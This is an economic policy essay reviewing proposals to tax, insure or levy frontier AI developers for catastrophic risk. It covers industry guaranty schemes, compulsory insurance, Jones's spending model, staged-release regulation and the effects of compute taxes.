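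Their case for a tax that pays for oversight is stronger. For the 2026 financial year, Congress provided up to $10 million for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that works on AI testing and standards. A levy on frontier developers could provide steadier funding, much as fees on tobacco companies help pay for tobacco regulation. The levy would not need to match the harm from each model, but it would reduce risk only to the extent that the regulators it funded reduced risk.

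In *Racing to Safety*, Eyal-Cohen and Arbel (2026) propose changing conduct mainly through subsidies. They estimate that AI companies invest tens to hundreds of times more in making systems powerful than in making them safe. They think US politicians will resist rules that slow only American companies in a race with China, so they would make safety work more profitable instead. Developers would get a tax credit for safety research, and consumers would get incentives to buy secure AI products. The government would also take back tax benefits from unsafe developers and spend the money on public safety programmes. The 2025 version, *Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future*, also included escalating tax penalties for companies that did not comply.

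A 20% credit cuts a developer's cost for $100 million of safety research to $80 million, but it doesn't make risk-taking, such as a dangerous training run, any more expensive. Taking back tax benefits does add a cost, but a developer can lose only what it received, regardless of how much harm it might do. The sums could still be large. Ramzanali puts the federal tax breaks of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia at $75 billion in 2025.

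### Making the industry pay for its own disasters

The IMF wanted banks to pay in advance towards the cost of winding up failed ones, whereas Friedman would have AI companies share the cost of a catastrophe after it happens. Friedman argues from the fact that a company can't pay more than it owns. Hurricane Katrina did about $125 billion of damage, and the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion by one estimate. A developer that caused a disaster on that scale would go bankrupt long before it had compensated everyone, so it has too little reason to prevent one. Competition makes this worse, because a company that slows down to work on safety may lose ground to its rivals.

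Under Friedman's scheme, the other frontier developers would have to pay victims whatever the responsible company could not. Suppose company A causes $500 billion of damage and can pay only $200 billion. If company B's risk score is twice company C's, B owes $200 billion of the remainder and C owes $100 billion.

Friedman's main model is the insurance guaranty association, through which US insurers cover the claims of a failed member. For the risk scores, he points to the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures US bank deposits and charges banks using formulas that include measures of risk. His own formula might use compute, parameters and AI revenue. These mostly measure size, so a careful developer would score no better than a careless one with the same figures.

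He expects the scheme to work mainly by giving companies a reason to watch each other. Today a developer that invents a better method of controlling AI gains little by giving it away. If the developer had to help pay for its rivals' disasters, it would want them to use the method too. Companies might also agree on safety practices and outside audits, perhaps with an exemption from competition law.

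Sharing the bill with rivals could encourage a company to take more risks. Friedman's simplest solution is to make rivals pay only after the responsible company has run out of money. But he hesitates to require this, because the company might be close to a breakthrough in safety, or might end up with worse owners. He suggests that rivals could pay earlier, perhaps as a loan. That would resemble a bank bailout and would encourage risk-taking in the same way.

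The scheme also depends on courts finding the first company liable. Coulter and colleagues' objection to charging banks after a crisis applies here too, because a catastrophe might frighten investors away from all AI companies at once, just when the surviving companies had to pay.

### Compulsory insurance and public backstops

Insurance collects money before a loss occurs. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work*, argues that risk-based premiums turn future losses into regular payments now, which a company can reduce by being more careful. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, so he has a professional interest in the idea.

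The effect is much like that of a Pigouvian tax. Suppose a developer has $20 billion and a 1% chance each year of causing $100 billion of damage. A safety measure that costs $300 million a year would halve that chance. Without insurance, the developer can lose no more than its $20 billion, so the measure reduces its expected loss by only $100 million a year and isn't worth buying. With full insurance at a fair price, the measure cuts the annual premium from $1 billion to $500 million, so the developer buys it. This works only if the insurer can see the precaution and adjusts the premium.

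A developer has little reason to insure against damage it could never pay for, so the government would have to make insurance compulsory. Trout wants the requirement to cover only catastrophic risks. Ideally, a few major developers would buy this insurance from a single mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. Its members would know the technology and have a reason to monitor each other. A developer could not meet the requirement with an insurer it alone owned, because the risk would stay within the company.

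American Nuclear Insurers is a precedent for specialized insurers, though not for mutuals, because investors own it. It employs nuclear engineers, inspects power plants and sets premiums partly on what the inspections find. Trout cites studies in which insurance reduced catastrophic pollution such as oil spills, although it sometimes made companies less careful about frequent, minor pollution.

Trout is less confident about risks that nobody has thought of. Insurers were unprepared for the attacks of 11 September 2001 and for the business closures of the pandemic, and afterwards they cut cover or raised prices. They also struggle with deliberate misuse, which is a large part of catastrophic AI risk. Trout most strongly criticizes national compensation funds, which he expects to encourage the most carelessness and do nothing to reduce harm. An AI levy that copied the flat rate in the IMF's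 plan could have the same problems.

Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, think insurers could offer businesses billions of dollars of cover for AI agents by 2030. But they say the most extreme risks will require new institutions, possibly including a mutual for frontier developers, special liability laws and government backstops, under which the state covers losses that private insurers can't. They also consider catastrophe bonds. Investors in these bonds earn interest but lose their money if a specified disaster happens, so the interest puts a market price on the risk. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes the bonds as a way to make developers adopt tougher safety standards.

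Trout and colleagues warn that an AI catastrophe with $100 billion of direct damage could cost several trillion dollars in lost output if it set off an economic slowdown. Premiums that covered only the direct damage would then be far too low to reflect the total harm, even if every claim were paid in full.

A government backstop could also recreate the problem that bank levies were meant to address, unless developers paid for it. Pringle (2026), in *If AI is going to destroy humanity*, reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has rejected the role of "liability shield" for AI companies. That may make developers more careful, but only if they and their investors believe the government would hold to it in a crisis.

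## Could a tax on AI risk be set correctly, and would it lower the risk?

An insurer, a guaranty scheme or a tax authority would have to estimate how much risk a developer creates. Acharya and colleagues designed a bank tax whose systemic part is the probability of a crisis multiplied by its severity and by the bank's own shortfall. No AI proposal adapts that formula, but its terms have rough counterparts for a frontier developer.

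### What would replace the terms of the bank tax?

Economists can estimate the probability of a banking crisis from the many that have happened. No AI catastrophe has happened, so estimates of its probability are opinions. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers. Their median estimate of the existential risk from AI was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question, so a tax based on the survey could double if the wording changed.

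Severity is easier to estimate, at least for the worst case. US agencies value a life at about $10 million in safety rules. That figure describes small risks. If each of 100,000 people would pay $100 to remove a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, the group would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. The United States has about 340 million people, so at that rate the loss of all of them would be valued at $3.4 quadrillion. This total leaves out people in other countries and future generations.

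The firm's own contribution is the hardest term to estimate. In a banking crisis, the total equity shortfall is the sum of the individual banks' shortfalls, so each bank's contribution is its own shortfall. An AI catastrophe might come from a single model, so a developer's contribution is the amount by which it raises the probability of the catastrophe, not a share of the losses. Those increases need not add up to the total risk. Suppose two companies are each about to release a model that criminals could use to make the same weapon. Once one model is available, the second adds little danger. Each company could argue that it owes no tax, because the other would have released its model anyway.

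Share prices on the stock market's bad days helped researchers estimate a bank's losses in a crisis. Share prices would help less with AI, because they reflect the owners' possible losses and leave out everyone else's. The closest AI equivalents of those bad days are minor accidents and failed safety tests, and nobody knows how to estimate the probability of a catastrophe from them.

If someone did know the probability, the tax on a training run would be that probability times $3.4 quadrillion:

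| Added chance of losing all 340 million people | Tax on the run | Expected harm per American |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | $340 million | $1 |
| 1 in 1 million | $3.4 billion | $10 |
| 1 in 100,000 | $34 billion | $100 |
| 1 in 100 | $34 trillion | $100,000 |

The last bill is larger than the annual output of the US economy, about $29 trillion, so it would work as a ban. Smaller risks are harder to tax correctly, because nobody can observe whether a run adds a one-in-a-million or a one-in-100,000 chance of catastrophe. Even if a developer could safely repeat the same run, it would need hundreds of thousands of repetitions to tell the difference. The developer would owe $3.4 billion for the lower risk, which a large company might pay, and $34 billion for the higher one, which might stop the run.

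The bank formula has a similar weakness, since Acharya and colleagues took the probability and cost of a crisis as given. But they could check their ranking of banks against the losses of 2007–2009. A government could rank AI models by compute, or by their results on tests for dangerous abilities, but it couldn't check the ranking in the same way because there has been no AI catastrophe.

### How much should society spend?

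Jones asks what society as a whole should spend on reducing the risk, not how to price individual training runs. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per person. Spread over two decades, that is roughly 5% of GDP a year. Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP by limiting economic activity in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. He does not claim that 4% was the right amount.

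Such sums make sense only if spending them reduces the risk, so Jones builds a model in which it may not. In the model, humanity faces a single risk of extinction some years from now. No amount of money can remove all of the risk, and each extra dollar removes less than the last. In the central case, the risk is 1% after ten years, half of it is removable, and spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The best policy in that case is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year, which cuts the risk only from 1% to 0.67%.

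Since nobody knows the true values, Jones ran the model 10 million times and drew them at random from these ranges:

| Assumption | Range |
|---|---|
| Extinction risk without any spending | 0–2% |
| Share of the risk that money can remove | 0–100% |
| Share of the removable risk that one year's GDP would remove | 0–99% |
| Value of a life | $5–15 million |
| Years until the risk comes due | 5–20 |

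On average, the optimal spending was 8.1% of GDP a year, or about $2.3 trillion for the United States. It was at least 1% of GDP in 65% of the runs. In 33% it was zero, because the risk was very small or spending reduced it too little. Jones placed no value on future generations in these runs. When he let the risk go as high as 10%, the average rose to 20.7% of GDP and the share of runs with zero spending fell to 12.8%.

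The ranges are assumptions. Every value within a range is treated as equally likely, so safety spending that barely works is considered as plausible as spending that works very well. The average of 8.1% is therefore less certain than the broader conclusion that society could justify spending a great deal. Jones's July 2025 slides still list the size of the risk and the effectiveness of the spending as open questions.

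A spending target also differs from a tax rate, because the target depends on how well money reduces the risk, while the tax rate depends on how much harm a developer's next step does. If safety research achieved nothing, the best amount to spend on it would be zero, but a developer would still owe $3.4 billion for a training run that added a one-in-a-million risk. Jones's model takes the development of AI as given, so it doesn't include a developer's decision about whether to start a training run.

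Jones ends by asking whether governments should tax AI chips and use the revenue for safety research, but he suggests no rate. A rate that discouraged dangerous training might raise far more or far less than the research would cost, so a government would have to decide whether discouraging that training or funding the research came first.

### What if the developer disagrees about the risk?

Even if a government trusted its own estimate, some developers would think it was wrong. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) models this disagreement with a single developer who can release a product to everyone, test it on a limited number of people first, or drop it. The product may harm people who don't use it, and the harm grows with the number of users. Nobody knows how large the harm will be, but the developer is more optimistic than the regulator.

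Suppose a product would earn $100 million and might do $2 billion of harm. The regulator puts the chance of this at 10%, so it expects $200 million of harm and wants to prevent the release. The developer puts the chance at 1%. If the tax is due only after harm occurs, the developer expects to pay $20 million and goes ahead. If the regulator instead charges its $200 million estimate before release, the developer drops the product, whatever it believes about the risk.

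A tax charged beforehand can therefore get the release decision right, but it gets the size of the test wrong. A test is valuable because a good result allows a profitable release. An optimistic developer expects a good result, so it wants to test on more people than the regulator would choose. To correct this exactly, the tax would have to depend on what the developer believes. If the regulator asked, developers would pretend to be more worried than they are, because that would lower their tax. With one rate for everyone, the most optimistic developers test on too many people and the least optimistic on too few.

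Guerreiro and colleagues' solution has two stages. If the risk looks high, the regulator first caps the number of people each developer can test its product on. Every developer would prefer a larger test, so each one tests on the maximum allowed, and the regulator doesn't need to know what any of them believes. Then everyone sees the results, and the regulator either allows full release or orders the developer to withdraw the product.

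Financial regulators already use a similar method. Since the UK's Financial Conduct Authority introduced "regulatory sandboxes" in 2015, more than 50 regulators have let firms test new products on a limited number of customers. Guerreiro and colleagues also point to Anthropic, which chose in April 2026 to restrict the release of its Claude Mythos model while it learned about the risks.

The paper's argument against taxes applies only to those with a constant rate per user, and their only flaw is that they lead developers to choose the wrong test size. An appendix describes a tax that works as well as the cap. It taxes all test sizes except the right one so heavily that every developer chooses the right one.

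The assumptions also fit a faulty consumer product better than a catastrophe. If harm grows with the number of users, a small test does little damage. But a model that helps one person build a biological weapon could do enormous harm even with few users, and a test on a few thousand people would probably not include that person. A developer could also lose control of a model before releasing it to anyone.

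The two-stage policy works only if the regulator can stop the harm by withdrawing the product. Guerreiro and colleagues briefly consider releases that nobody can reverse, and say the regulator should allow or forbid them based on its first estimate of the risk. That estimate is as hard to make as the one needed to set a tax. Since testing has no value in this case, a tax imposed before release would work as well as a ban.

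The model uses the regulator's beliefs to evaluate every outcome, so if the developer is right and the regulator is too pessimistic, the "optimal" policy will block useful products. It also includes only one developer in one country, so no developer or country can fall behind a rival by stopping to test.

### Would a tax on compute make developers safer?

*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models how the price of compute affects safety when AI companies are racing each other. A compute tax would raise that price. Each company buys compute and divides it between performance, which improves its chance of winning, and safety, which lowers the chance of a disaster that hurts everyone.

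When compute becomes more expensive, companies have a reason to use less of it for both performance and safety. Whether this lowers the risk depends on how much harder it is to make a more capable system safe. Suppose performance grows with the square root of the compute devoted to it and, for a system of given performance, the odds of avoiding a disaster grow with the square root of the compute devoted to safety. If a company quadruples its compute for both, performance doubles, and the extra safety work alone would double the odds of avoiding a disaster. But if doubling performance makes safety four times harder to achieve, those odds end up at half of what they were, so more compute is dangerous and a tax would help. If better performance makes safety no harder, the odds double, and a tax would make a disaster more likely.

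For identical companies, a higher price improves safety if and only if

θ > α / β

Here α measures how fast safety grows with compute, β how fast performance grows with compute, and θ how fast safety gets harder as performance rises. In the example, α and β are both 0.5, so a tax helps if θ is above 1.

Jensen and colleagues checked this result by solving the model for many sets of values, but did not prove it in general. They also kept the number of companies fixed, so the model does not cover a tax high enough to drive some of them out. They had some evidence that safety improves with compute, but much less than they had for performance. Without a good estimate of θ, a government can't be sure that a compute tax would increase safety.

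Jensen's summary, *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, concludes that changing compute prices alone does not look especially promising. It says taxes or subsidies that depend on conduct, such as a discount for passing a safety audit, are "probably much better". If the tax depended only on compute, developers might do what taxed banks did and shift to risks the tax doesn't cover, for example by using better algorithms to get more dangerous abilities from the same compute. A government could exempt compute used for safety work, but developers would then want to label as much of their work as possible "safety".

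The economist Brian Albrecht opposes any tax on compute. In *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea* (2026), published in the newsletter Economic Forces, he points out that compute is an input to drug discovery, weather forecasting, fraud detection and much else, so a tax would raise costs across the economy. He cites a result by the economists Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees that governments should not tax inputs. But that result concerns the best way to raise money, and does not rule out taxing an input whose use harms other people.

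Albrecht's other argument, which bears more directly on a Pigouvian tax, is that compute may benefit people who don't pay for it, because chipmakers learn from each other's production and inventors build on new AI models. If those benefits are larger than the harms, compute should be subsidized instead of taxed. Albrecht is wary of such arguments, since people can use them to assert almost anything about AI. He is also mainly criticizing taxes meant to slow automation or raise revenue.

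To tax catastrophic risk, a government would subtract the benefits to other people from the expected harm, so a training run with $3.4 billion of expected harm and $1 billion of such benefits should owe $2.4 billion. Weather forecasters and frontier developers may use the same chips, but forecasting adds hardly any catastrophic risk. A tax on only the largest training runs would spare most of Albrecht's examples. It would also ease his worry about defining taxable compute, since nobody would have to decide whether a video game counts.

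### Is a rough tax better than none?

A government that doesn't tax AI risk has still set a price of zero, which is right only if the harm is zero or is offset by benefits to others. Faivre and Cen suggest that a uniform rate on a measurable proxy for the harm may be the best available option when the exact cost is unknown.

A tax can be set at the wrong rate and still be better than no tax. Suppose developers cut training by the same amount for each extra dollar of tax, and each unit of training adds the same harm. The loss from a wrong rate then grows with the square of the error, so any tax below twice the true harm is better than none. If the true harm from a run is $3.4 billion, a tax of $1 billion or $6 billion would be better than no tax. A tax of $3.4 billion would also be better than none if the run adds a risk greater than one in two million. A government unsure of the risk can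 therefore set a low tax, which would still do some good.

This is a reason to accept a wrong rate, but not a wrong tax base. If more expensive compute leads developers to neglect safety, even a low tax on compute will add to the risk, though by less than a high one.

Collecting the money beforehand also answers Coulter and colleagues' objection to charging banks after a crisis, because the developer doesn't have to survive the disaster to pay. Guerreiro and colleagues find that when developers have limited liability, taxes collected after the event fail even if everyone agrees about the risk. Taxes collected beforehand still lead to the right final decision on release, although the developer may again run too large a test.

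### Moving abroad, and harm that money can't repair

Albrecht expects that if the United States taxed compute alone, developers would avoid the tax by training their models in places with cheaper power and lower taxes, such as Canada or the Gulf states. The United States would then lose revenue and oversight and might be no safer, because a dangerous model could harm Americans wherever its developer trained it. By contrast, when a factory moves abroad to escape a tax on local smoke, the air at home gets cleaner.

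A tax in one country could also make the race closer. If US companies are ahead and only they pay the tax, their rivals may catch up. In Jensen and colleagues' model, safety tends to be lower when competitors are evenly matched, because each has more to gain from cutting corners.

A government could tax its own companies on the AI training they do anywhere in the world, much as the UK levy covered the overseas business of UK-based banks until 2021. It could also tax any company that sells a model in the country and hasn't paid a similar tax elsewhere. Neither tax would apply to a foreign developer that sells nothing in the country. Guerreiro and colleagues call international cooperation "essential" when AI does harm across borders.

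The revenue also could not repair the worst outcomes. The fund the IMF wanted could help close a failed bank in an orderly way, but if an AI catastrophe killed everyone, there would be nobody left to compensate. Against that risk, the money is useful only if the government spends it in advance, for example on safety research or inspections.

The tax could still deter developers, but a developer that expected large enough profits would pay the $3.4 billion and train the model. If the true risk were one in 100,000, the tax would be $30.6 billion too low. The UK government repeatedly changed the rate of its bank levy as it learned how much the levy raised, but raising the rate of an AI tax after an irreversible catastrophe would not make up for having set it too low.
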